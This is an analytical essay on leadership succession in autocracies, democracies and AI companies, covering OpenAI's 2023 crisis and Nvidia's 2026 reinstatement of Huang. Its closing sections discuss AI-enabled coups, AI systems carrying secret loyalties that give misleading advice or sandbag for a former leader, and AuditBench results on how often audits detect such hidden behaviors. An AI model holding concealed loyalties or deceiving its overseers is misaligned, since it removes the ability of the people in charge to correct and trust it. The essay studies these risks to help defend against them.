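Term limits also usually hold. *After Putin* (Kendall-Taylor and Frantz 2022) cites research by Kristin McKie on leaders who reached the end of their final permitted term between 1975 and 2018. About a third tried to get around the limit, and about half of those failed, so the limit held roughly five times out of six. These figures cover all leaders who faced such limits, not only dictators. But of 13 authoritarian leaders who did extend their terms between 1992 and 2009, 12 stayed in power for at least another decade or died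 in office.

### When rulers die in office

Most regimes survive a dictator's death in office, although the theory suggests that this is their most dangerous moment. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz (2016), in *When Dictators Die*, concluded that such deaths rarely bring political change. Their figures, given in Good Authority's *What happens when ailing dictators die?*, cover all 79 autocratic leaders who died of natural causes in office between 1946 and 2012.

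| How the leader left | Regime intact the next year | Regime intact after five years | Coup in the same year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural death | 87% | 76% | 6% |
| Any other way | 43% | 32% | 32% |

Other summaries of this research give different numbers, mostly because they leave out the time window. An earlier article by Kendall-Taylor and Frantz, *Death of a dictator never ushers in democracy*, reports that 92% of regimes survive but doesn't state the period. *Autocratic Succession and Access to Foreign Finance* (Sharman, 2024) cites a 25% chance of collapse, which is close to the five-year figure.

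Kendall-Taylor and Frantz attribute the calm to the people the dictator leaves behind. A dictator who dies in office has ruled for 16 years on average, and the people around him have chosen to support him rather than challenge him. They want to keep their positions, so they quickly agree on a successor.

The comparison makes natural deaths look safer for regimes than they are, for two reasons. First, the other ways rulers leave office include coups and revolts, many of which aim to end the regime. Second, if the elite remove a sick ruler because they fear what will follow his death, his removal counts as a coup, so the remaining natural deaths are the cases where nobody saw enough danger to act early.

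Institutions still seem to matter. Highly personalized dictatorships, which lack a strong party or a military that can manage the succession, collapsed in 22% of cases when the leader died, compared with 6% for institutionalized ones. But the elite sometimes managed a smooth handover by ignoring the written rule. When Islam Karimov of Uzbekistan died in 2016, the constitution called for the chairman of the Senate to take over. The prime minister did so instead, and Good Authority described the transfer as seamless. Sharman notes that in Chad and Togo sons succeeded their fathers although the constitution named somebody else. Agreement among powerful people can evidently replace a rule, though nobody can count on it in advance.

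A living predecessor can be harder to deal with than a dead one. Nursultan Nazarbayev gave up Kazakhstan's presidency in 2019 after 29 years and chose Kassym-Jomart Tokayev to succeed him, but kept real power as chairman of the Security Council. When protests broke out in January 2022, Tokayev forced him out of that post and had powerful figures linked to him arrested. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz describe the elite rushing to declare their loyalty to Tokayev, just as Singh's officers rushed to back a side once they thought it would win.

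### Leaders who took power by force

Leaders who take office by breaking the rules often lose it the same way. In Archigos, a dataset of the world's political leaders, 308 entered office irregularly between 1945 and 2015, and 158 of them (51%) also left irregularly. Of the 1,472 who entered regularly, 213 (14%) left irregularly. These figures don't establish that breaking a succession rule causes the next break, because they mix democracies with dictatorships, and countries with weak institutions will have more irregular entries and exits.

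Taking power violently can protect a leader from being removed. In *The Rise Predicts the Fall*, Sudduth and Bell (2018) studied 773 people who took control of non-democratic governments between 1950 and 2016. Leaders who had overthrown a whole regime, through a rebellion, mass protests or a major coup, were three to five times less likely to be forced out than leaders who had gained power through a reshuffle inside the regime. Sudduth and Bell think this is because overthrowing a regime proves to rivals how strong a leader's supporters are. A leader who inherits office has not given rivals that proof.

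The protection from a violent entry faded over time. In the first year, by their estimates, a leader who entered by the normal rules had about 6.6 times the odds of falling to a rebellion, protests or a regime-changing coup as one who had overthrown the old regime. By the tenth year, the ratio was about two. A violent entry gave no clear protection against assassins, foreign armies or plots by the leader's own colleagues.

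A lawful successor may be weakest just after taking over. A succession rule can name the right person and still leave everyone unsure how many people will support them. Public declarations of support could reduce that doubt without a fight, but Sudduth and Bell did not test this.

### Do secure rulers simply adopt more rules?

Most of these studies examine how succession rules affect rulers. In a 2023 working paper, Sharman instead examined which rulers have successors in the first place, and the findings could undermine much of the earlier work.

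Sharman first estimated the risk of a successful coup for each country in each year, using 23 facts such as the leader's age, the size of the economy and whether there was a ruling party. The estimates came from a random forest, which combined the predictions of 1,000 decision trees, each built from a different random sample of the data. Given one year with a coup and one without, the model would assign the coup year a higher risk about 89% of the time. Sharman then compared each autocracy with itself over time, using data on 103 countries from 1961 to 2006. When a country's coup risk rose by ten percentage points, its chance of having a vice president fell by about four to five and a half points. Only a fifth of the observations had a vice president.

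Sharman argues that a vice presidency is a good way to reward an ally, but that because of the crown-prince problem only a secure ruler can safely create one. Robert Mugabe, for example, created Zimbabwe's vice presidency in 1987, just after absorbing the main opposition party and gaining control of nearly every senior appointment. If most rulers behave this way, countries with successors will have fewer coups even if the successors do nothing to prevent them.

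A calculation with invented numbers shows how large this illusion could be. Suppose half of all dictators are secure, with a 2% chance of a coup each year, and half are insecure, with a 10% chance. Suppose also that having a successor doesn't change anyone's risk.

| | Secure rulers who have a successor | Insecure rulers who have a successor | Yearly coup rate with a successor | Yearly coup rate without | Apparent protection |
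|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong selection | 50% | 20% | 4.3% | 6.9% | 38% |
| Selection of the size Sharman estimated | 22% | 18.6% | 5.7% | 6.1% | 7% |

With strong selection, a researcher who couldn't tell secure rulers from insecure ones would wrongly conclude that successors prevent more than a third of coups. Selection of the size Sharman estimated would make successors look only slightly more protective than they are. But that estimate covers only changes within a country, because Sharman's method deliberately removes lasting differences between countries, which could be much larger. The objection is therefore more damaging to studies that compare stable countries with unstable ones than to Kokkonen and Sundell's comparisons within states.

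Sharman's evidence has gaps too. Only 39 of the countries in the data ever gained or lost a vice president, so the comparison over time depends on them. The estimate is also imprecise. In the simplest model, a ten-point rise in coup risk could plausibly go with a fall of about one to eight points.

One of Sharman's examples also suggests that coups can destroy succession rules, which would produce the same correlation without any ruler deciding that a successor was too dangerous. In El Salvador, the estimated coup risk reached 20% in 1979, when a coup succeeded, and 45% the year after. The new junta suspended the vice presidency and filled it again in December 1980, after the risk had fallen. This fits Sharman's numbers, but the people who closed the office had just carried out a coup.

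Nobody seems to have published a direct reply to Sharman, who argues in the 2024 paper that succession rules can reduce turmoil during a vacancy and can also be a sign that the ruler was already secure. African autocracies with such rules were more likely to issue government bonds between 1990 and 2016. This finding doesn't settle the dispute, because investors could be responding to the rules or to the rulers' existing security.

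The two sides disagree less than they seem to. A vice president is more like a king's brother than a king's young son, because he is usually an adult with a following and the president can often dismiss him. Kokkonen and Sundell also found that this kind of successor made rulers less safe, so an insecure dictator would be sensible to avoid having one. The case that succession rules reduce violence once a ruler has gone is now stronger than the case that they protect a sitting dictator, which is fairly weak. The stronger case rests mainly on the study of natural deaths, though most of the evidence for it comes from kings.

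### Applying this to AI companies

Nearly all of these studies measure how safe the ruler is or how long the regime lasts. The board of an AI company should instead want control to pass to the right person without a fight. A rule that makes a chief executive hard to remove would count as a success in most of this research but could be a disaster for the company. A deputy of about the same age may make the chief executive less secure, as brothers made kings less secure, but the board doesn't necessarily need to worry about that.

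The 16% and 49% figures also can't be used as odds for companies with and without a succession plan, because a chief executive has far less to lose than a king had. There are too few frontier AI companies to run a statistical test on them, and Sharman's objection would apply there too. A company whose directors trust one another will find it easy to agree on a plan and would probably have had a calm handover anyway.

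Meng's distinction seems more useful, although applying it to companies is an inference. If a company's plan names an acting chief executive, but the current chief executive can dismiss everyone who would carry it out, the plan is closer to Guinea's constitution than to Tanzania's. The plan can bind someone only if the people who carry it out keep their posts long enough to act and have some practical control of the AI system. Companies can also go to court, so they may need to give insiders less power than a dictatorship does.

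Companies also resemble the states that had not yet used their succession laws. Meng quotes Samuel Huntington's view that an organization's adaptability is in doubt while it still has its first set of leaders. Anthropic's founders still hold most of the general shareholder vote, so its arrangements have not been tested by a handover from its first leaders. DeepMind passed an easier test when it changed chief executives in August 2026, because Pichai had authority over both the old one and the new one.

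Sudduth and Bell's finding may help explain what followed OpenAI's 2023 crisis. Altman's return showed how many employees would support him, which could have discouraged later challenges, as a successful rebellion does. The parallel is loose because he was returning to a job he had held days earlier. If it holds, the protection should fade over the years, and it would never have protected him from his closest colleagues.

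A company's board has authority over both the chief executive and the deputy, at least on paper, while a dictator has nobody above him to keep his successor in check. The board can appoint a successor on limited terms, as in the second version of the Friday-night example. If it can enforce those limits, having a successor is less risky for a company than for a dictator.

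## The gap between one leader and the next

Even when a company has chosen its next leader well, several things can go wrong before that person takes over. Nobody may be able to give a valid order, as in the Friday-night company without an emergency plan. Two people may each have a plausible claim, forcing the security staff to choose between them. The departing leader may keep giving orders without the authority to do so, because the passwords still work and everyone is used to obeying. Elected governments have faced all of these problems for much longer than AI companies have.

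### How losing becomes routine

Democracies, by design, let the incumbent's opponents take power. When a governing party loses an election and leaves office, political scientists call this alternation. In *Acquiring the Habit of Changing Governments Through Elections* (2015), Adam Przeworski counted 544 changes of power through elections between 1788 and 2008, and 577 through coups. He found that alternation came more easily once a country had been through it for the first time.

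A hypothetical example shows why experience might matter. Suppose a party that has lost an election could keep power by force with probability 0.3, and would have a 0.5 chance of winning the next election if it were fair. If the party thinks there is only a 0.5 chance that the winners will hold a fair election, leaving office gives it a 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 chance of returning to power, so it does better to fight. If the winners have previously lost an election and left on time, the party might instead put the chance of a fair election at 0.9. Leaving then gives it a 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 chance of returning to power, so it leaves.

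Sharman's objection to the studies of dictators applies here too. Countries where losing is already safe will have more alternations, so the habit of alternating may be partly a sign of safety rather than its cause. Rich democracies also rarely collapse, and controlling for income can't remove every difference between them and poor ones.

If practice helps, AI companies have had little of it. Google had changed its chief executive in 2001, 2011 and 2015 before it reorganized DeepMind. Nvidia had kept the same chief executive for 33 years when it suddenly needed a new one in November 2026. Two companies can't establish a pattern, and a company's chief executive doesn't hand over to an opposition party, but the contrast is consistent with Przeworski's finding.

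### The American transition of 2020–21

The United States first transferred power from one party to another in 1801, and the transfer in 2021 was violent despite 220 years of practice. The gap between election and inauguration is long, about eleven weeks. During that time the old president keeps full power, while the winner gets briefings and office space but no authority. Under the Twentieth Amendment, the old term ends at noon on January 20, whether or not the president agrees to leave.

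News organizations called the 2020 election for Joe Biden on November 7. The head of the General Services Administration, the agency that releases money and office space to an incoming team, did not recognize Biden as the apparent winner until November 23. In seven states, supporters of Donald Trump signed certificates claiming to be the state's electors, the people who formally cast its votes for president. Trump then pressed Vice President Mike Pence, who would preside over Congress's count on January 6, to reject Biden's electors or send the question back to the states. Pence refused. A crowd of Trump's supporters broke into the Capitol and stopped the count for several hours, and Congress finished it before dawn the next day.

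The legal theory behind the pressure on Pence was weak. Pence's counsel, Greg Jacob, later testified that John Eastman, the lawyer promoting it, had conceded that the Supreme Court would reject it unanimously. But the governing law, from 1887, was so confusingly worded that people could publicly claim the vice president had a choice. As with Singh's officers, the outcome depended on whether enough people could believe that others would go along.

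Congress rewrote the law in the Electoral Count Reform Act of 2022 and passed a companion law on transitions with it.

| What people could dispute in 2020–21 | Rule since 2022 |
|---|---|
| Whether the vice president may reject or delay votes | The role is ministerial, with no power to settle disputes |
| Which list of electors counts if a state appears to have sent two | The one certified by the governor, or by another executive whom state law named before election day, unless a court orders a change |
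| Whether a legislature can choose its own electors after the vote | Only laws passed before election day apply, and a state can extend voting only after an extraordinary and catastrophic event |
| How easily members of Congress can force a debate on a state's votes | One fifth of each chamber must object, on one of two grounds; one member of each used to be enough |
| How long a challenge to a certificate can last | Governors certify six days before the electors meet, and a three-judge federal court hears candidates' challenges quickly |
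| Who gets transition help if nobody concedes | After five days, each candidate still in contention |

Nearly every change in the Act removes someone's discretion or sets a deadline for using it. Governors and judges keep some discretion, so a governor willing to certify the loser could still start a crisis, though a court could end it sooner than before. The Act also does nothing about crowds. It was first used in January 2025, when Vice President Kamala Harris presided over the count of an election she had lost. Nobody objected, but she had conceded two months earlier, so the count did not test the new rules.

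The Act also did not limit the departing president's powers, including the power to order a nuclear strike. According to Bob Woodward and Robert Costa's book *Peril* (2021), General Mark Milley, the country's senior military officer, was worried enough on January 8 to tell the officers who handle launch orders to involve him in any such order. Milley advised the president but had no place in the chain of command. He was improvising a limit on an outgoing leader because the law provided none. Some people thought this was prudent, while others thought it was a dangerous intrusion by a soldier into civilian authority.

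### A president on the operating table

At 2:27 p.m. on March 30, 1981, John Hinckley shot President Ronald Reagan outside a Washington hotel. Surgeons operated on Reagan under general anesthetic, so he could not give orders for several hours. Vice President George H. W. Bush was on a plane over Texas without a secure voice line and did not reach the White House until about 7 p.m.

Senior officials gathered in the White House Situation Room, where the national security adviser, Richard Allen, ran a tape recorder. Shortly after four, a spokesman told reporters on live television that he could not say who was running the government. Secretary of State Alexander Haig hurried upstairs and announced, "As of now, I am in control here," pending Bush's return. He placed himself directly after the vice president in the constitutional order, but the law puts the speaker of the House and the president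 pro tempore of the Senate ahead of the secretary of state. He also told reporters that the government had not raised the military's alert level. But downstairs, the defense secretary, Caspar Weinberger, had told bomber crews to be ready to reach their aircraft faster because Soviet submarines were patrolling a little closer than usual, and the two men then argued about it.

Haig was thinking of the order in which officials become president, and Weinberger was thinking of the military chain of command, which runs from the president to the secretary of defense, so each man could believe he was following the rules. Haig was probably trying to reassure the public and foreign governments, and nobody has shown that he meant to take power. The Friday-night security team would have the same trouble with a well-meaning deputy.

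The United States already had a rule for this in the Twenty-fifth Amendment, ratified in 1967 after the murder of President Kennedy. It lets a president who expects to be unconscious hand power to the vice president by letter and take it back the same way. If the president can't or won't write, the vice president and a majority of the heads of the executive departments can declare the president unable to serve, and the vice president becomes acting president at once. A president who disagrees can reclaim the office in writing. If the vice president and the department heads dispute that within four days, Congress has 21 days to decide, and the president gets the powers back unless two thirds of each chamber vote that the president is unable to serve.

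After Reagan was shot in 1981, the White House counsel, Fred Fielding, had papers ready to transfer power to the vice president under the Twenty-fifth Amendment. Another aide, Richard Darman, put them in his safe, and nobody signed them. Officials feared that a transfer would alarm the public and make Reagan look weaker than he was. The amendment specified the successor and the procedure, but somebody had to be willing to start it, and everyone who could owed their job to Reagan. A chief executive's deputies would probably hesitate for the same reason. Later presidents made the step routine by signing letters that temporarily transferred power during planned medical procedures, as George W. Bush did in 2002 and 2007 and Biden did in 2021.

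### Standing orders for nuclear weapons

Nuclear commanders can't wait for a cabinet meeting, since a missile could arrive within minutes, so the United States gives the vice president a duplicate of the president's equipment. The president carries a card with codes that prove the president's identity to the military, and a military aide carries a briefcase of plans and communications gear. The duplicate proved useful in 1981, when FBI agents collected Reagan's belongings as evidence and, by several accounts, took the card. But a second set can also be lost. On January 6, 2021, an aide was carrying the vice president's briefcase as Pence fled from the crowd.

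A second set helps only if one of the two people is alive and reachable. Declassified documents show that in the late 1950s President Eisenhower secretly authorized certain senior commanders to use nuclear weapons on their own if an attack had cut them off from Washington. From 1961 to 1990 the Air Force kept a general in the air at all times, ready to take command if the ground headquarters were destroyed. British prime ministers write a letter for each missile submarine at the start of their term, telling its commander what to do if an attack has wiped out the government. Officials destroy the sealed letters unread when the prime minister leaves office.

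Peter Feaver, a political scientist who studied American nuclear command, described the underlying difficulty as an "always/never" dilemma. Weapons should always work when a legitimate leader orders their use and never otherwise. Authorizing commanders in advance makes it more likely that somebody can respond, but it also adds people who could start a war by mistake or on purpose. Any arrangement that shortens the gap between leaders by giving more people authority carries the same risk.

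An AI company should usually lean toward "never". Few of its decisions have to be made within minutes, and most of those are decisions to stop something, such as cutting off a thief's access or shutting down a malfunctioning system. The company can let several people stop a system without letting all of them release a model or change whom it obeys. This argument is an inference from a very different technology, and it would be weaker if companies began using their models to defend against attacks that move faster than people can confer.

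### Five days at OpenAI

OpenAI had six directors in November 2023: Altman, Brockman, the chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and three people from outside the company, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. On Friday the 17th, around noon in San Francisco, Sutskever told Altman on a video call that the board had dismissed him. Sutskever and the three outside directors had made the decision. The board made the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, interim chief executive. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor and the supplier of its computing power, learned of the dismissal only minutes before the public did. Brockman resigned that evening, and three senior researchers followed.

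On Saturday the chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, told employees in a memo that the dismissal was not a response to malfeasance or anything related to the company's finances, safety or security. The only explanation staff had left was a breakdown in communication. Investors began pressing for Altman's return. Sutskever later testified that the directors discussed a merger with Anthropic that weekend, which would have put Anthropic's leaders in charge, but the idea was soon abandoned.

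On Sunday Altman came to the office to negotiate, using a guest badge. Murati, whom the board had appointed two days earlier, was working to bring him back. That night the directors replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch. Shortly before midnight Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI laboratory at Microsoft.

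By Monday morning, employees were signing a letter threatening to follow them unless the whole board resigned. More than 700 of about 770 eventually signed, including Murati and Sutskever, who said publicly that he regretted his part in the dismissal. On Tuesday, Bloomberg reported that Shear, now chief executive, had also threatened to leave unless the board could document its reasons for the dismissal. Late that night, OpenAI announced an agreement for Altman to return under a new board of three: Bret Taylor as chair, Larry Summers, and D'Angelo, the only member who stayed from the old board. Altman formally resumed the post on November 29.

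OpenAI's board had full legal authority throughout. It appointed two chief executives in three days, no court questioned either appointment, and Altman could come back only because the directors agreed. The board presumably kept custody of the weights as well, in the sense that OpenAI's employees controlled access to them. The outcome depended on staff knowledge, because a frontier developer without its researchers and engineers can run its model for a while but can't repair or improve it.

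Threats to resign usually have less force, because a departing researcher loses access to the data centers and the model. But Microsoft owned the data centers, and Nadella said in interviews that it also had the rights it needed to continue the work without OpenAI. The employees could leave together and keep building. This also weakened the directors' best argument for holding out, which was that a non-profit board with a duty to humanity might reasonably let the company collapse if it thought the work dangerous. A collapse would have moved most of the work to Microsoft, where the board had no say.

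It also helped Altman that employees were about to sell some of their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at around $86 billion, and the crisis put the sale in doubt. The board also explained so little that nobody could defend its decision. A board with a documented case and a successor the staff respected might have split the staff, so the episode doesn't prove that researchers can always overrule directors. The law firm that later reviewed the dismissal concluded that the board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. According to OpenAI's summary of the review, the directors had not expected their decision to destabilize the company.

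OpenAI has since restructured, and Stokel-Walker reports that its non-profit foundation can appoint and remove every director of the commercial company. This strengthens legal control over the company, though legal control was not what failed earlier.

### DeepMind and Nvidia in 2026

DeepMind's change of leadership in August 2026 left almost no gap between leaders. Google announced Hassabis's departure from the top job and Kavukcuoglu's appointment together, and Kavukcuoglu was already DeepMind's chief technology officer. He did not inherit the title of chief executive. Nolan reported that he runs DeepMind as a senior vice president under Pichai, so some authority moved up to Pichai. Hassabis stayed on as chair, and a predecessor who keeps a prominent post can become a second source of orders, as Nazarbayev did in Kazakhstan. Pichai can quickly settle any dispute between them, so the case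 doesn't show what would happen at a company whose chief executive resisted the handover.

Nvidia came closer to that. It makes the chips that most AI models run on, not frontier models of its own, so custody of a frontier system and its instructions were not at stake. In early November 2026, after reports that a foreign intelligence service had targeted its founder and chief executive, Jensen Huang, Nvidia's board opened an independent investigation. Two days later, the independent directors hired outside counsel. Huang admitted to an affair with a woman suspected of spying for China, though the attorney general said the Justice Department had reached no conclusion about her.

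Huang was in a weaker legal position than many founders. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) explained in *Jensen Huang built Nvidia into a $4 trillion AI giant* that he was Nvidia's largest individual shareholder but could not choose the board by himself. His shares carried under 4% of the votes. On November 12 he resigned as chief executive, president and director, and Nvidia announced in the same statement that its finance chief, Colette Kress, would be interim chief executive while the board searched for a permanent one. The board also appointed Harvey Jones as the company's first chair.

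At that point the case looked like the opposite of OpenAI's. *The resignation of Jensen Huang marks the end of an era* (Whitehead and Nash, November 16, 2026) argued that Nvidia's one-vote-per-share structure had kept Huang accountable to an independent board, and that founders' voting power was removing this check at companies such as SpaceX and Anthropic. The next day Jones told investors that the board did not intend to bring Huang back.

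Six days later the board voted unanimously to reinstate Huang. Staff, investors and prominent technology founders had campaigned for his return, and Nvidia's shares had fallen sharply. CBS News' *Inside Trump's effort to reinstate Jensen Huang as Nvidia's CEO* describes a weekend of planning by administration officials, who gave the company assurances. In *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO*, Huamani and Madhani (2026) quote President Trump as saying that the board had done "what we wanted them to do". The shares opened 33% higher on news of the reinstatement.

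It is hard to say which pressure decided the matter. Trump had reason to exaggerate his part. Nvidia confirmed that senior officials had given the board "input", but only on national security, and said that meetings with Huang had satisfied the directors about his candor and ability to lead. One analyst quoted in *Nvidia board votes unanimously to reinstate Jensen Huang* (Nolan, 2026) thought the board had no choice. If the directors mainly worried that Huang might be a security risk, the government's assurance was relevant new information, and changing their minds was not necessarily weak. But they changed their minds before their own investigation had finished.

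Critics thought the precedent set by reinstating Huang would outlast the scandal. In the Associated Press's *Nvidia board joins Jensen Huang under scrutiny after reinstating embattled CEO* (2026), Peter Cohan, a management scholar at Babson College, said that Huang now knew he could get away with anything. In *Nvidia shows what happens when a board forgets its job*, Patel (2026) made the investors' complaint that they can't value a company whose board neglects its duties. The board did keep some new checks. Its investigation continues, a committee of independent directors now oversees export controls and national security, and the company is hiring a chief compliance officer. Whether these checks constrain Huang will depend on whether the people who hold the posts can risk opposing him, which is Meng's test for dictators' institutions.

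Nvidia's interval was much better run day to day than OpenAI's. Everyone knew for all 11 days that Kress was in charge, and no reports have emerged of staff refusing her orders. But that did not settle whether Huang's departure was final. Both boards had appointed only temporary replacements, so they could bring back the old chief executive without dismissing anyone. A permanent successor would have had their own claim to the job and supporters to defend it, much as an heir acts as a barrier in Konrad and Mui's model. However, a board that removes a chief executive in a hurry rarely has a permanent successor ready, and choosing one in advance brings back the crown-prince problem.

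Nvidia's case also confirms a worry from the Friday-night example, that officials can affect who leads a company without issuing an order. The government had no vote on Nvidia's board, but it regulated the company's exports and had criminal investigators looking at one of its business partners. Its opinion therefore had more influence than any shareholder's could.

### Rules for the interval

These cases suggest some rules that a company could adopt before it needs them. The rules are inferences from a few cases, mostly in governments, and each has a drawback.

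The first need is a successor who takes over automatically, without a new vote, when any of a stated list of events occurs. The plan should name several successors in order, because the first may be unreachable or implicated in the scandal that removed the leader. The events should include doubtful cases such as a coma or a disappearance, and somebody other than the successor should declare that one has occurred. Under the Twenty-fifth Amendment, a vice president can't declare the president unable to serve without the support of department heads. At a company, two independent directors and a doctor could make the declaration. People whose careers depend on the absent leader should not make it, given how Reagan's aides behaved.

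Like a crown prince, an automatic successor may be tempted to hasten the leader's removal. The company can reduce the temptation by barring the acting chief from the permanent job, but it may then lose its best candidate, and a chief who is known to be temporary may have little authority over staff who will keep their posts. The acting chief may also turn against the board, as happened at OpenAI, where the first interim chief sided with the ousted chief executive within two days. A board planning a dismissal therefore needs to know beforehand whether its acting successor will support it, but asking may reveal the plan.

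Caretakers also need narrower powers than the leader they replace. By unwritten convention, Australia's governments avoid major policy decisions, important appointments and large contracts between the dissolution of parliament and the appointment of a new government, but they continue ordinary administration. For a frontier developer, the equivalent would be the limits the board set for the deputy in the second version of the Friday-night example. The acting chief could still keep services running, fix security holes and shut down a dangerous system.

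Limits on a caretaker's powers become harder to maintain the longer the caretaker serves. Belgium took 541 days to form a government in 2010 and 2011. Its caretaker ministers were supposed to handle only current business, but they prepared a national budget and, with parliament's approval, sent fighter jets to Libya. They could hardly have left everything until a coalition formed. A company's caretaker would face similar pressure within weeks, because competitors keep releasing models and making offers to its staff. The limits therefore need an exception controlled by someone other than the caretaker, such as one that requires a vote of two thirds of the directors.

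A freeze on irreversible acts protects whoever eventually wins control. It would cover publishing weights, deleting backups or records, selling the company, granting an exclusive license and retraining a model to follow different principals. The freeze should apply to everyone, including the board and the departing leader. One exception is canceling the departing leader's keys, because leaving them active is often the bigger risk.

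People can exploit a rule that freezes releases during any dispute about authority, because anyone who wants to block a release only has to start a dispute. Delay can also cause irreversible harm, for instance when fixing a security flaw requires a new version of the model. And no rule can stop employees from leaving. During OpenAI's five-day leadership crisis in 2023, 700 employees were free to leave for Microsoft, and their departure would have been more consequential than anything else that happened.

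Successors do better if they already know what the leader knows. Harry Truman had been vice president for 82 days when Franklin Roosevelt died in April 1945, and he knew almost nothing about the atomic bomb. The secretary of war mentioned it to him that evening and gave him a full briefing 13 days later. A planned handover can include weeks of overlap, as DeepMind's apparently did. An emergency allows no overlap, so the people on the succession list need regular briefings beforehand.

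Two leaders should not have the authority to give orders at the same time. In the American transition, the president-elect prepares for eleven weeks while the outgoing president governs, and only one of them can sign an order at any moment. This keeps orders unambiguous, but it leaves full power with someone who may have been voted out and has little left to lose. A company can shorten that period or limit the departing leader to caretaker powers. Briefing more people also adds risk, because anyone who knows where the keys are and how the defenses work could later use that knowledge to seize control or take it to a rival.

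Every gap between leaders needs an end date and a rule for what happens if nobody has agreed by then, because that rule shapes the bargaining. Suppose a board is split evenly between two candidates. Each side values its own candidate at 10, the other side's at 0 and a compromise at 6. If the acting chief stays on during a deadlock, and one side likes the acting chief as much as its own candidate, that side gets 10 by refusing to agree, so it will never accept the compromise. If the choice between the two candidates instead goes after 30 days to an outside arbiter whose decision neither side can predict, each side can expect only 5 from holding out, so both accept the compromise.

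The numbers are invented, and a real deadline can force a poor choice or give a stranger the final say over a very powerful company. A deadline can also come too late to matter. Nvidia's directors reversed themselves after 11 days, long before most searches for a chief executive would have ended. A board could bind itself not to reappoint a leader who left under investigation until the investigation is complete. That rule would have kept Kress in charge for longer and given the directors an answer to the president's request. But it would have hurt a board that had made an honest mistake. At OpenAI, it might have left the directors with a chief executive nobody would work for while the staff moved to Microsoft.

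## How advanced AI makes seizure during a handover easier

OpenAI's staff could overrule its board in 2023 because the company couldn't carry on without them. People who seize countries also depend on others' cooperation. A general needs soldiers to hold the capital, then clerks, engineers and businesses to keep the country running. Davidson told AXRP that a military government in Ghana became so unpopular that it handed power back to a more democratic one.

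In Forethought's April 2025 report, Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued that AI could remove this weakness. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, but few were in mature democracies, where soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect one another to be. AI soldiers and officials would have whatever loyalties their developers gave them. The argument concerns AI that surpasses the best human experts at strategy, weapons design and hacking, and that can control robots able to replace soldiers. They accepted that this was far beyond the AI of the time.

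"AI-Enabled Coups" identifies three things that would raise the risk of a coup: AI workers that openly obey one leader, AI workers with secret loyalties, and exclusive access by a few people to the most capable systems. The paper is about the takeover of a country at any time, so applying its argument to handovers, and to companies, is an inference.

### An incumbent who need not leave

AI systems could become openly loyal to one leader without anyone planning a coup. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a developer builds an AI system to replace its senior engineers and trains it to follow any legal instruction. Some engineers also want ethical limits, but managers persuade the company that these would slow the work. In another scenario, an army buys robots during an international crisis. The developers train the robots to obey both the law and the head of state, but nobody decides which takes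 priority if the two conflict.

When a board dismisses a chief executive, the decision takes effect because people stop following the old leader's orders. Suppose AI agents do most of the work at the Friday-night company and take instructions from the chief executive personally. A dismissed chief executive could then keep the company running without persuading any researchers to stay. The directors would have to cut the agents off, and whether they could would depend on who had custody of the system.

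A president who tries to seize or keep power also needs other people's help. Trump's attempt to stay in office in 2021 failed partly because Pence and others refused to help. Davidson said that American soldiers' commitment to the Constitution makes it very hard for a president to get their help with a coup, but that robots might have no such commitment. He thinks a head of state could rely on open loyalty alone, with no secret loyalty for anyone to uncover, by publicly insisting that military AI should obey the commander-in-chief.

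Davidson suggested on AXRP that it might be enough for 10% of the AI systems to be loyal to the person seizing power, if the other 90% did nothing in a constitutional crisis. This is a problem for any rule that requires AI systems to stand aside while people dispute who is in charge, because a small group that ignored the rule would meet no resistance. A freeze on irreversible acts works only if someone can still act against a person who breaks it.

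Forethought warns that a new ruler could later replace even loyal allies with AI, which gives human supporters a reason to refuse to help early on. But supporters don't always foresee that a ruler will discard them. North Korea's old elite, for example, backed an heir who then pushed them aside.

### A predecessor who keeps influence after leaving

Tokayev could end Nazarbayev's influence in Kazakhstan because he knew which office Nazarbayev still held. A new chief executive who inherited an AI model secretly loyal to their predecessor might not know there was anything to remove. The model could seem normal while giving the new executive misleading advice or less than its best work.

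Replacing the model might not help either. Developers increasingly use their current models to build the next ones, and Forethought argues that a secretly loyal system could pass its loyalty on to the models it helps build. The old leader's influence could then survive several generations of models, even if the new leader had authorized each one.

However, leaving office would also make the predecessor's secret loyalty more likely to be discovered. Davidson pointed out that a company that had created a secret loyalty would have to worry about someone testing a stored copy of the model years later with better methods. A departing chief executive leaves the stored copies and the training records with a successor who has good reason to examine them. A secret loyalty therefore seems more useful to a leader who expects to choose the successor, or who doesn't expect to leave at all.

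### What audits can find

An alignment audit investigates whether a model has hidden objectives. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 language models for *AuditBench* to test how well such audits work. They gave each model one of 14 hidden behaviors and trained it not to admit to the behavior when asked. The behaviors ranged from constant flattery to what the researchers labeled a secret loyalty, a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions.

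An AI agent then questioned each model and finished with ten guesses about what the model was hiding. The researchers counted a run as a success if any guess was right, and repeated the test 16 times for each combination of model and tools.

| What the agent faced | Runs in which it found the behavior |
|---|---|
| All models, using ordinary conversation | 35.5% |
| All models, with the best extra tool | 58.0% |
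| The easiest group of models, averaged across tools | 51.3% |
| The hardest group of models, averaged across tools | 22.2% |

The best tool used a second AI model to generate many varied prompts. On the hardest group, no tool improved on ordinary conversation by more than about two percentage points. Some tools made the agent perform worse because it followed false leads or relied on the tools' output instead of exploring for itself.

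These numbers could overstate or understate how well real audits would work. Ten guesses are generous, and the researchers warn that behaviors they deliberately added may be easier to find than ones that develop more diffusely. But the agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, and a more capable agent would probably do better. The percentages also average over all 14 behaviors, so they aren't detection rates for secret loyalties.

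Auditors' access to a model seems to matter a great deal. Sheshadri and colleagues describe two earlier exercises from 2025. In one, three of four human teams found a model's hidden objective. In the other, auditors who could only talk to the models failed to identify the ones that were deliberately underperforming. Audits can also raise false alarms. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026), which tested for secret loyalties directly, a small model with no added loyalty still gave loyal-looking answers to extreme prompts 70% of the time.

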